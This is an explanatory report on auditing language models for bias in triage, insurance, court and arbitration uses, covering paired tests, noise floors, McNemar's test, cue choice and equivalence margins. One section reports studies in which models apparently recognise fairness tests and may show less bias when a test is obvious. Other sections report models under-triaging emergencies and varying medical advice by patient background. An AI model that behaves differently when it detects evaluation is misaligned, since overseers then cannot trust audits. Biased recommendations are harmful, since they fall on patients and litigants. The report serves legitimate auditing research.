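# Auditing large language models for bias in legal and healthcare decisions

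## Bias, audits and the use of language models in courts and clinics

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Hospitals, insurers, law firms and courts now use them, or tools built on them, to sort patients by urgency, write up consultations, review claims and draft judgments. One model may handle many thousands of cases. If it tends to treat one group worse, that tendency repeats across all of them, and a patient or litigant who sees only one case has little chance of noticing. A bias audit is an organised attempt to find and measure such a tendency.

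### How a language model is made

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The developer's software gives the model a passage, and the model predicts the next token, which is usually a word or part of one. The software compares this prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a discharge letter or a statement of claim.

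Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In a further stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like those. Developers also train newer models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and code.

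Specialised models for courts and clinics usually start from a general one. The Faxin legal model, which China's Supreme People's Court launched in late 2024, is built on a general model called MiniCPM, which the University of Cologne's *AI for China’s Courts* (2026) traces to Alibaba's Qwen. A bias in such a tool could come from the general model's training text, the legal material added later, or the people who marked the answers. The UK Government's *AI Insights*, a guidance document on bias in language models, calls bias "fundamentally unavoidable" because the models learn from human writing. Models may unavoidably absorb bias, but that does not establish whether a particular decision changes with a patient's race. The same guidance reports that developers can significantly lower measured bias by fine-tuning a model further, using perhaps 30,000 examples drawn from groups that the original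 text underrepresents.

A language model may give different answers to the same question. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different word early on can change the rest of the answer. An operator can set the software to always choose the most likely token, which removes most of the variation but often not all of it. The computers that run the model round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on how many other requests they are processing, and this can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. An auditor therefore has to know how often the decision changes when the identical prompt is run again (the noise floor) before attributing a changed decision to a patient's race.

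### Current uses in healthcare

Triage means sorting patients by urgency and sending them to the right service. By June 2026 the software company OneAdvanced had completed a pilot of Care Navigator LLM, a language model it trained on online consultation requests from NHS patients, with identities masked. The model categorised requests more accurately than a control group of GPs, according to TelcoNews UK's *OneAdvanced & NVIDIA test sovereign AI for NHS triage* (2026), though the figures are the company's own. A far larger scheme is under way in the NHS App, where NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* promises an AI triage tool to more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and to every user by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, which both language models and simpler software can do.

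Patients can also ask a chatbot directly what care they need and how soon. In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions. It rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were, according to Pulse Today, a British news outlet for GPs. For instance, it directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to be seen within 24 to 48 hours when they needed to go to an emergency department immediately. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

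Hospitals have begun to use "ambient voice" tools, which record a consultation, transcribe it and write a summary. NHS England is supporting a national rollout, starting with outpatient appointments. In a pilot at St George's Hospital in London, emergency clinicians saved an average of 47 minutes a shift. They presumably save that much because they leave most of the tool's text unchanged, so any bias in a summary has a good chance of entering the patient's record.

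In insurance review, an insurer decides whether to pay for care that a doctor has recommended. In a 2024 survey of large American health insurers, 37% reported using AI for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) and 44% for adjudicating claims, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026). The products on sale include both generative tools, which write text, and predictive tools, which only score or classify.

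A prominent case from 2026 is WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Since 1 January, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) explains that private technology companies run the reviews and can earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. Its own account, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), describes widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Hanson reviewed a later batch of letters from the same lawsuit and judged that they did not establish that anyone had lost medically necessary care. The government invited the contractors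 to use "artificial intelligence and machine learning" but did not specify language models, so WISeR's problems cannot be taken as evidence about language models in particular.

### Current uses in law

Legal chatbots are often meant for people who cannot afford a lawyer. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice is working with Microsoft to bring "AI-lawyer" chatbots to women in Malawi. Mystal's *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?* (2026) calls the project laudable, though the essay is otherwise hostile to AI in the courts. Lawyers also use AI heavily. LexisNexis, which sells legal software, surveyed 404 legal professionals in mainland China and found that 88% used AI tools, 20 percentage points more than a year earlier. Caixin Global's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It’s Not Ironclad* (2025) lists summarising case files among the common tasks. In Caixin Global's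 *China’s Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026), Li Bin, a senior partner at a Beijing law firm, urged judges to review the details of a case personally and not to rely on AI summaries alone.

Courts in China have gone furthest in using language models to draft judgments. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court built a system on specialised language models in 2024, and it now covers 85 procedures, from case filing to document preparation. In *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, Zheng (2026) reported that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens of other Chinese cities are to adopt the system. The court supplied those numbers, and a year-on-year comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes. American courts have moved more slowly, which Ferrari, Narang and Chien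 (2025) attribute to early trouble with risk-assessment tools, an emphasis on due process and judicial autonomy, and decentralised judicial governance.

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. Both parties must opt in. The association trained the system on past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to AAA-ICDR (2025). The system extracts the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award, according to *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026). The parties check the summary of their own submissions, and a human arbitrator revises the draft and issues the award. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not yet produced an award as of March 2026.

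### Deciding and informing

In some of these uses, the output takes effect without anyone reviewing it first. A person who reads in a chatbot's answer that an appointment tomorrow is soon enough may stay at home. The NHS App tool either sends the patient to a service or gives a clinician the information to set priorities. This is somewhat at odds with the protocol for an outside evaluation of NHS triage, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), which states that final decisions in AI triage at present "remain subject to human review".

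A person signs the decisions in the court and arbitration examples and the denials under WISeR, but it is harder to establish how much that person decides. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contractors, even though a clinician must review every denial.

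Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a Chinese court's use of a language model to write judicial opinions. They found that judges routinely reach an initial decision, have the model write reasons for it, and then revise those reasons. Although the model does not choose the winner, it may still do harm, because a fluent justification can harden the judge's initial beliefs, including any errors and prejudices. Liu and Li drew this worry from behavioural research, and their own experiment with judges gave mixed evidence for it. The workload in Shenzhen, 744 cases a year or about three every working day, is one reason to take the worry seriously.

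Official rules require a human role. For example, guidelines that the Shenzhen court issued jointly with SRIBD, a research institute, and Tsinghua University allow AI only as an auxiliary tool. A Canadian decision has set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how much reliance is too much and how anyone could tell. An auditor with access to the drafts can partly answer this by counting how often the person departs from the model's version and checking whether that happens equally often for different groups.

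### Three senses of bias

People use the word bias for at least three faults, and a model can have one of them without the others.

The simplest form of bias is different treatment of otherwise identical cases. For example, a Black patient and a white patient have the same clinical details, but the model recommends strong pain relief for only one of them. An auditor can check for this with a paired test, giving the model the same case twice and changing only the demographic detail. The auditor does not need to know the right answer, because the model's two answers should match whatever it is.

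To compare error rates between groups, an auditor needs to know the right answer in each case. ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies overall, but it might have missed 52% in every group, or 40% in one and 64% in another. The kind of error also matters. COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending (it is not a language model), became the standard example after the news organisation ProPublica examined it in 2016. As Mystal recounts, ProPublica found that the program often overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white ones, while the company that makes it answered that it was wrong about 40% of the time for both. Both statements can be true, which is one reason statisticians have several competing formulas for fairness.

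Bias can also appear in the quality or tone of what a model writes, even when no decision changes. A note might record that one patient "reports" pain and another "claims" it, or a summary for a judge might leave out one side's best evidence. The UK Government guidance distinguishes "representational" harm, which comes from how text portrays or omits a group, from "allocational" harm, which concerns who gets a job, a treatment or a loan. In a clinic or a court, representational harm easily leads to allocational harm because the next reader acts on the text.

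A model can have one of these faults without the other. Suppose it handles the English of native speakers well but that of recent immigrants badly. It could pass every paired test that changes only a stated nationality, since both versions of the case use the same words, and still make more mistakes with real immigrants, who describe their symptoms differently.

### When a difference is warranted

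Some differences in how a model treats demographic groups are correct. Under the World Health Organization's thresholds, a haemoglobin level of 125 grams per litre counts as anaemia in a man but is normal in a woman who is not pregnant, so a model that gave both the same diagnosis would be wrong about one of them. A woman of thirty with lower abdominal pain should get a pregnancy test. In law, a sixteen-year-old defendant may belong in a youth court with different sentences, and since 2005 the US Supreme Court has barred the death penalty for anyone who was under eighteen at the time of the crime.

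In each of these cases, the attribute changes the correct answer. In medicine, this happens when good evidence links the attribute to the likelihood of a disease or the effect of a treatment, even after accounting for everything else in the record. In law, it happens when a legal rule makes the attribute relevant. The attribute should affect only the decisions it is relevant to, so a woman's sex is a reason to order the pregnancy test but not to take her pain less seriously.

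Some differences stay in dispute for years. American laboratories long used a formula that raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients, which could delay their referral for a transplant. In 2021 the country's two main kidney organisations recommended a formula without race. A model trained on older textbooks may still apply the old adjustment, and an auditor who relied on the same textbooks would mark the result correct. It is safer for clinicians or lawyers to write down which differences they expect, and why, before anyone sees the model's answers.

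### Who audits, and what they examine

Companies often check their own systems. UnitedHealth, the American insurer, has an AI Review Board of clinicians, scientists and other experts that reviews its models for accuracy and fairness, according to Kiowa County Press' *AI vs. AI*. In-house reviewers, whether at the developer or at an organisation that uses the model, can see data and logs that outsiders cannot, but their employer chooses what to publish. Nearly a third of health insurers do not regularly test their models for bias, according to Insurance Business' *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*.

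A paid contractor is an outside firm hired by the developer or user. It brings an outside perspective, but the client usually sets the scope and can choose another firm next time. A strictly independent audit comes from a party that did not build the system, does not sell or use it, and is not paid based on the result. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) has recommended opening insurers' models to independent auditors.

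A university's involvement does not guarantee independence. In *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care*, the University of Manchester proposes to study whether AI triage works fairly for all patients, but it would work with Patchs, a company that sells such triage, and would help develop the models. The NHS evaluation by Shaw and colleagues, from Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe, comes closer to strict independence. Its funder requires a journal article by contract, which makes it harder to withhold an unwelcome result.

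One way to audit a model is to send it test cases and study its answers, but results from one field are a poor guide to another. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) scored eight models for fairness on twelve datasets, from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning fairer. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.81 on a set of clinical questions and 0.28 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, whereas a small Llama model from Meta scored 0.35 and 0.78. Some of that reversal may be an artefact, since a weak model that does badly for everyone can show small gaps between groups, and newer models have since replaced both. The scores are still a good reason not to accept a medical result as evidence about a legal tool.

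An audit of a deployed system covers the model, the operator's instructions, the documents the model can consult, the screen, and the people who supply the input and read the output. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a randomised study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own, but was far less accurate when members of the public supplied the information. They left out details or misread the reply, and the model sometimes put too much weight on a single term or gave inconsistent answers about similar symptoms. Even a result for the model alone applies only to the tested combination of version, prompt, settings, numeric precision and serving software.

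Auditing an organisation involves checking whether it tests its tools, keeps records, and answers complaints and appeals. An organisation can fail such an audit even if its software is unbiased. Hanson reported that in February 2026 Medicare's administrators wrote to Zyter, the WISeR contractor for Arizona, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to patients or their doctors. Zyter said the problem was technical and had not affected the clinical reviews, but patients who never receive a decision cannot appeal it.

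## How a paired test works and how it can mislead

Social scientists used paired tests on people for at least fifty years before anyone tried them on language models. They sent employers, landlords and officials matched applications that differed only in a sign of the applicant's race or sex, and counted the replies.

### From invented résumés to language models

The best-known example is from the American job market. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) responded in 2001 and 2002 to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65%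 of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

Language models allow a more controlled version of this experiment. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés and rely on randomization to balance the differences between them. A model that retains nothing between requests can judge the same file under both names.

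In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues ran a paired test in 2024 with 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They changed the names, pronouns and other hints in each application to make eight versions, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and asked eight models to score each version from 1 to 5 for hiring. As a check, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. The models generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. For race, this is the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan had found among employers.

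The steps are the same for a clinical or legal tool:

1. The auditor freezes the case, including the instructions to the model, so that every word stays fixed.
2. The auditor varies one demographic cue, meaning whatever signals the person's group: a stated label, a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation.
3. The model decides each version of each case, in a form that the auditor can count, such as yes or no to a strong painkiller.
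4. The auditor compares the two decisions within each pair. The share of pairs in which the decision changes is the flip rate.

A paired test shows whether the model responds to the changed word, which is a weaker claim than saying that race caused the decision. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that their effects are technically about the "racial soundingness of names". A patient of another race might also have had a different address, different doctors and a different medical history, and swapping the name in a record changes none of these. This limitation matters most when a test finds no difference. A tool that deleted every name before reading the file would pass a name test, but it could still penalise people for a race or sex that it inferred from the rest of the file. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could accurately infer both from applicants' files without names or pronouns.

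### How often a model disagrees with itself

A flip rate means little without the noise floor, the share of decisions that change when the auditor reruns the identical prompt. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured it for clinical agents, models that triaged a patient, ordered tests, read the results, reassessed, prescribed and wrote up the visit. The researchers ran each of sixteen invented cases ten times unchanged and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Ten runs give 45 pairs of runs to compare for each decision in each case. For the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the two decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 pairs, or 8.7%.

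The average covers wide variation between decisions. The decision to escalate to intensive care changed in 2.2% of pairs, and the decision to advise caution with controlled drugs changed in 17.9%. The prompt gave no criteria for the second decision, so some of its instability may come from a vague question. With only sixteen cases, the figures for individual decisions are rough. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model gave the same answer all ten times, so all of the disagreement came from the other 21, which were close calls. Across six models, the pooled floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Two small models of almost the same size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, were at opposite ends of that range, so an auditor cannot guess the floor from a model's size.

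A pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. When they described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions changed, but 5 of 24 also changed when the description stayed the same. The researchers later discovered that they had reworded one prompt in the reference condition, which contaminated both counts.

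Making the software always choose the most likely token, a setting called temperature zero, can remove this disagreement, but it can also hide a real difference between groups. The setting removed all disagreement in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own machine. The answers from a model they reached through a commercial service still differed in 2.3% of pairs. If a hospital's tool runs with normal randomness, a test at temperature zero examines a different system. A model that recommends a drug 90% of the time for one group and 80% for another would typically recommend it every time for both at temperature zero, and the difference would vanish. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the main model's floor, but it would also shrink that ten-point difference to about five.

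The noise also depends on the hardware. *Same Model, Different People (2026)* compared which people's decisions flipped when the same model ran at reduced numerical precision on two types of graphics chip. Of the decisions that flipped on either chip, only 38% flipped on both. For two serving programs on a single chip, the overlap was 19%. A noise floor, like any other audit result, therefore applies only to the configuration tested, meaning the exact combination of model, settings and software.

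Averages are much steadier than individual decisions. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reran its triage questions unchanged, and the average rates moved by only about 1.1 percentage points. Flips in opposite directions mostly cancel, so an auditor can detect a small overall difference even when single cases are noisy.

### The flip rate to expect

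Suppose a model recommends a drug with probability *p* when a case describes a patient from group A, and with probability *q* when it describes one from group B. If the auditor runs the group A version twice, the answers differ if the model recommends the drug only the first time or only the second. Each of these outcomes has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the noise floor for group A is 2*p*(1 − *p*). It is zero when the model always gives the same answer and peaks at 50% when it recommends the drug half the time. For group B, the noise floor is 2*q*(1 − *q*).

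Now the auditor runs each version once. The answers differ if A gets a yes and B a no, or the reverse, so the expected flip rate is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

The average of the two floors is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*), or *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*². Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², which is (*p* − *q*)². So

expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (difference in probability)².

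Because the last term is a square, real differences between groups barely raise the flip rate. Suppose the model recommends a drug with probability 0.9 for group A and 0.8 for group B. The floors are 18% and 32%, which average 25%. The ten-point difference adds 0.1 squared, or one percentage point, for a flip rate of 26%. An auditor who saw 26% against a floor of 25% would probably conclude that nothing was wrong.

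The model can look even better if the auditor measures the noise floor for only one group, as many would and as Bellibatlu and colleagues did in their study. If that group were B, with its floor of 32%, the flip rate of 26% would be below the noise floor, even though the model favours group A in every case.

The formula assumes that the random draws for the two versions are independent. Some auditors deliberately link the draws by giving both versions the same seed, the number that fixes their sequence. Young and Matthews (2026) did this in their pain audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

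### Testing the direction

The evidence of bias in this example is in the direction of the flips. In 1,000 cases like it, the expected results are:

| | Drug for group B | No drug for group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug for group A** | 720 | 180 |
| **No drug for group A** | 80 | 20 |

The decision changes in 260 cases. In 180 of them, the patient from group A gets the drug and the patient from group B does not, and in the other 80 the reverse happens. The flip rate adds these two numbers together, so it does not show that the changes favor group A more often.

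McNemar's test ignores the pairs in which both patients get the same decision and checks whether the remaining pairs, the flips, go one way more often than the other. If the cue makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so the 260 flips would split about 130 to 130, usually give or take 16 or so. Chance alone would produce a split of 180 to 80 less than once in a hundred million tries. The size of the bias is (180 − 80) / 1,000, or ten percentage points.

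Bertrand and Mullainathan used similar reasoning. Of the employers they wrote to, 111 favoured the white names and 46 favoured the Black names. More than 80% called nobody back and so revealed no preference. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used McNemar's test to audit model decisions and detected biases of between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, which would be hard to see in a flip rate.

The test needs at least six flips to get below the usual 5% threshold. With only four, even if all went the same way, chance would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. The cases must also be independent, so running ten cases a hundred times each does not amount to a thousand cases. Opposite biases can also cancel out. If a model undertreated women with chest pain and overtreated women with migraine, the flips might balance, and the auditor would find the problem only by testing the two conditions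 separately.

### Rewording as a second baseline

Rerunning an identical prompt shows how much a model's answers vary when nothing changes. But changing "he" to "she" also changes the text, and models react to almost any change of text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used 919 medical exam questions to compare swapping the patient's sex with paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the sex alone. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference well within chance.

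They then revisited an earlier study of 100 patient cases, which had reported that two Llama models were sensitive to the patient's sex and to writing style. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than rerunning the same prompt would produce. Twelve of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. No edit to the patient's sex had a significant effect.

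This is good evidence that many published flip rates overstate bias. It is weaker evidence that the models treat the sexes equally, because these comparisons measured how much the answers changed but not in which direction, so they could miss a small, consistent bias against women. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too high, and 100 cases is a small sample.

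Yang and colleagues found such a tilt elsewhere when they tested for a direction. They asked the model Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's sex to female cut the model's odds on "professor" by about 40%, but it flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The model usually gave one answer such a high probability that even a large shift in the odds did not change it. Measuring the odds is far more sensitive than counting flips, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

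### The choice of cue

Auditors often choose a single cue, such as a name, and treat the result as the model's bias towards the group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, checked whether different cues agree, using 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked GPT-5.2 and two small open models whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to ask for, or whether an employer or someone else was breaking the law. In each case the right answer did not depend on the user's race or sex. The researchers signalled race in four ways:

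- a note giving the user's first name, such as Tyrone
- a question rewritten in African American English, a dialect that researchers have also used to test criminal judgments
- an earlier conversation between a model and a real user of that race
- an explicit label, such as "Black male"

Researchers measured how much adding an identity cue to each prompt changed the answer. When the type of cue was the same, the changes for Black and white users were closely matched, with a correlation of about 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). When the group was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was only about 0.66. The type of cue affected the answers more than the group it signalled.

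A high correlation doesn't rule out a uniform gap, however. If a model quoted every Black user $1,000 less, the two sets of movements would still correlate perfectly. More worryingly, the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one cue showed Black users doing better while another showed them doing worse, by more than chance would explain. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time for race and a little under a quarter of the time for sex.

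One reason is that models often miss the cue. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, 9.7% from dialect and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. But a cue can also change a model's answers without the model inferring race. OLMo 2, one of the small models, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three, presumably because it was reacting to the grammar and vocabulary. A patient who speaks the dialect is affected the same way whether the model reacts to inferred race or to the wording, but a developer would have to fix the two problems differently.

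Tonneau and colleagues state several limits of their study. They tested only Black and white, male and female users in an American setting, and allowed only yes, no or a number as an answer. They compared the dialect with standard English, which is not a specifically white way of writing. A model's stated guess about race is also not direct evidence of what happens inside the model.

A separate team reached a compatible result with other models and more kinds of task. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models. Average answers correlated strongly across cues, but the differences between groups varied by cue, and explicit labels produced larger differences than subtler cues. Explicit labels are also the least natural of these cues, since few people state their race when asking about a rash. An auditor would do better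 to start with the cues the deployed tool will receive and to report the results for each one separately.

### Rating, ranking and list order

The form of the question may matter as much as the cue. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of model decisions, mostly about hiring. Two found that models favoured women or minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. Some of the audits that disagreed had tested the same models.

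To see whether the format was responsible, Lukk gave 14 models 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated each appeal on its own, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked several appeals side by side. These effects were small. The reason the person needed money had a much larger effect, with models giving less to people whose own choices had caused the trouble.

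Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took twelve files in each field, put forty names on them, and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated a file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four files with ties allowed.

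The researchers had planned 36 comparisons between groups, of which about two would look significant by chance, so they applied a statistical correction that required stronger evidence for each. None of the 36 was significant after the correction. The reversal did not appear either. Job applications with Black names did score slightly higher when rated alone, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, about half of what Lukk had found, and loan applications showed a similar gap. There may therefore be a real but tiny tilt in favour of Black applicants.

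The order of the files also affected the rankings. The first file in a list gained 0.11 places on average. In comparable units, this was about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the two could be equal. If an auditor always listed the white patient first, this advantage would look like racial bias. Rotating the order fixes this in the test, but in a real triage queue the patient listed first would still have the advantage.

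Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake of their own. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications in that part of the experiment. After they corrected for this, the effect of the rewording was 0.01 points.

Their study has substantial limits. They used only names, and did not measure whether each model inferred the race a name was meant to signal. They tested only twelve files per field. They ran the models at temperature zero and, where possible, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When they switched reasoning on for two models, the rating gap in hiring shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009. They also allowed ties, unlike earlier audits that forced a strict order, and forcing an order may have caused part of Lukk's reversal. They state that their results do not certify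 any deployed system as fair or unfair.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may show less bias when the test is obvious. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. The racial gap was $36 when the appeals were identical apart from the names, and $121 when each name came with a different story, which made the comparison less obvious.

To test whether models can recognize a bias test, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. When the request contained the same application under four names, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time, and gave a similar answer in their own words 89% of the time. The models also ranked all four versions equally every time.

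The models may have been hiding their preferences, or they may have ranked the applications equally because that is the correct answer for identical applications. The researchers also made sets in which the four versions differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models again ranked them all equally, and again described the request as a fairness test 89% of the time. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Lukk's $36 gap is open to the same doubt.

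When the comparison was disguised among applications of different quality, only 2% of the models' own descriptions mentioned fairness or bias. With the multiple-choice question, the figure was 70%, but it was 74% for sets that contained no demographic comparison, so the list of options evidently prompted the answer. When a model saw a single application, it never volunteered that the request was a fairness test. This is reassuring for the usual paired test, which sends each version of a case separately, though a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

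### Planted disparities and equivalence margins

A test that finds no bias may have been unable to find any. One way to check is to plant a disparity of known size and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in their triage rankings, measured in standard deviations:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
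| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detects the two larger disparities. For the two smaller ones, the interval includes zero, so the analysis could easily miss a bias of that size. The largest demographic effect measured on rankings was 0.049. Planting a disparity in the results tests only the statistics, not whether the model noticed the cue. Yang and colleagues tested that by swapping the patient's sex and asking "Is this patient male?" The smaller of their two models changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger 96%. As a control, they made the patient one year older, which should not affect the answer, and found almost no effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

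An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Before the test, the auditor sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Afterwards, the auditor calculates the range of differences compatible with the data, usually a 90% confidence interval. If the whole range lies inside the margin, the auditor can say that any bias is negligible. If part of it lies outside, the result is inconclusive, even when the measured difference is close to zero.

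Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the gaps that Lukk had published: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. In hiring, the upper limit on the rating gap was 0.084 points, inside the margin. That gap was distinguishable from zero, at least before correction, but still negligible by the chosen standard. The first round of hiring rankings was too imprecise, so the researchers added 12,000 ranked applications, which lowered the limit to 0.052 places, also inside the margin. They did not extend the triage rankings, where the smallest effect they could reliably detect was 0.232 places. They found no bias in those rankings but could not rule it out.

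The auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the data, since almost any result looks negligible if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift (2026)* treats margins worked out afterwards only as "exclusion bounds," which rule out effects above a certain size but do not show that smaller effects are unimportant.

A margin fixed early can still be the wrong one. A gap that another researcher published for charity appeals has no particular meaning for patients. Clinicians or lawyers are better placed to say what difference would harm someone, and they would also need to consider how often the tool will run. If a triage tool sent one group to emergency care only two percentage points less often, that would affect 2,000 of every 100,000 patients in the group.

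## Experiments on medical decisions

Early experiments on medical models mostly examined what the models wrote about race, and few tested whether a decision changed. In 2023, Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about discredited racial ideas in medicine, such as the old race-based formula for kidney function, and repeated each question five times. According to Young and Matthews, every model endorsed some of these ideas, though its answers varied from run to run. In 2024, Zack, Lehman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write teaching cases, and it described men too often even for conditions such as COVID-19 that are about as common in women. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports, however, that GPT-4 showed no consistent bias against any group when it listed possible diagnoses for a given case.

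### A thousand emergency cases in 32 versions

In April 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published a much larger experiment. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with a different patient background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models sometimes changed their advice on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health even though the clinical details were identical. They recommended advanced imaging such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which later summarized the experiment, reports that the models recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+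 patients than for other groups, and that the patterns held after correction for multiple comparisons.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a smaller first version of the study, explains the method and gives effect sizes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Each case had a control version with no social description and 23 versions that added one, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high income". The models answered four multiple-choice questions: whether the case was urgent, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

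The size of the effect varied widely by question. With all nine models combined, Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to count as urgent. Individually, only two models showed a significant difference in urgency, while all nine did in mental-health assessment. GPT-4o's mental-health assessment score was 73% higher for unhoused patients than for the control, and Qwen-2-72B's was 36% higher for bisexual patients. Effects on admission and testing fell in between. Phi-3.5-mini's admission score was 13.6% higher for unhoused patients, and Qwen-2-72B's testing score was 7.4% higher for patients with high incomes.

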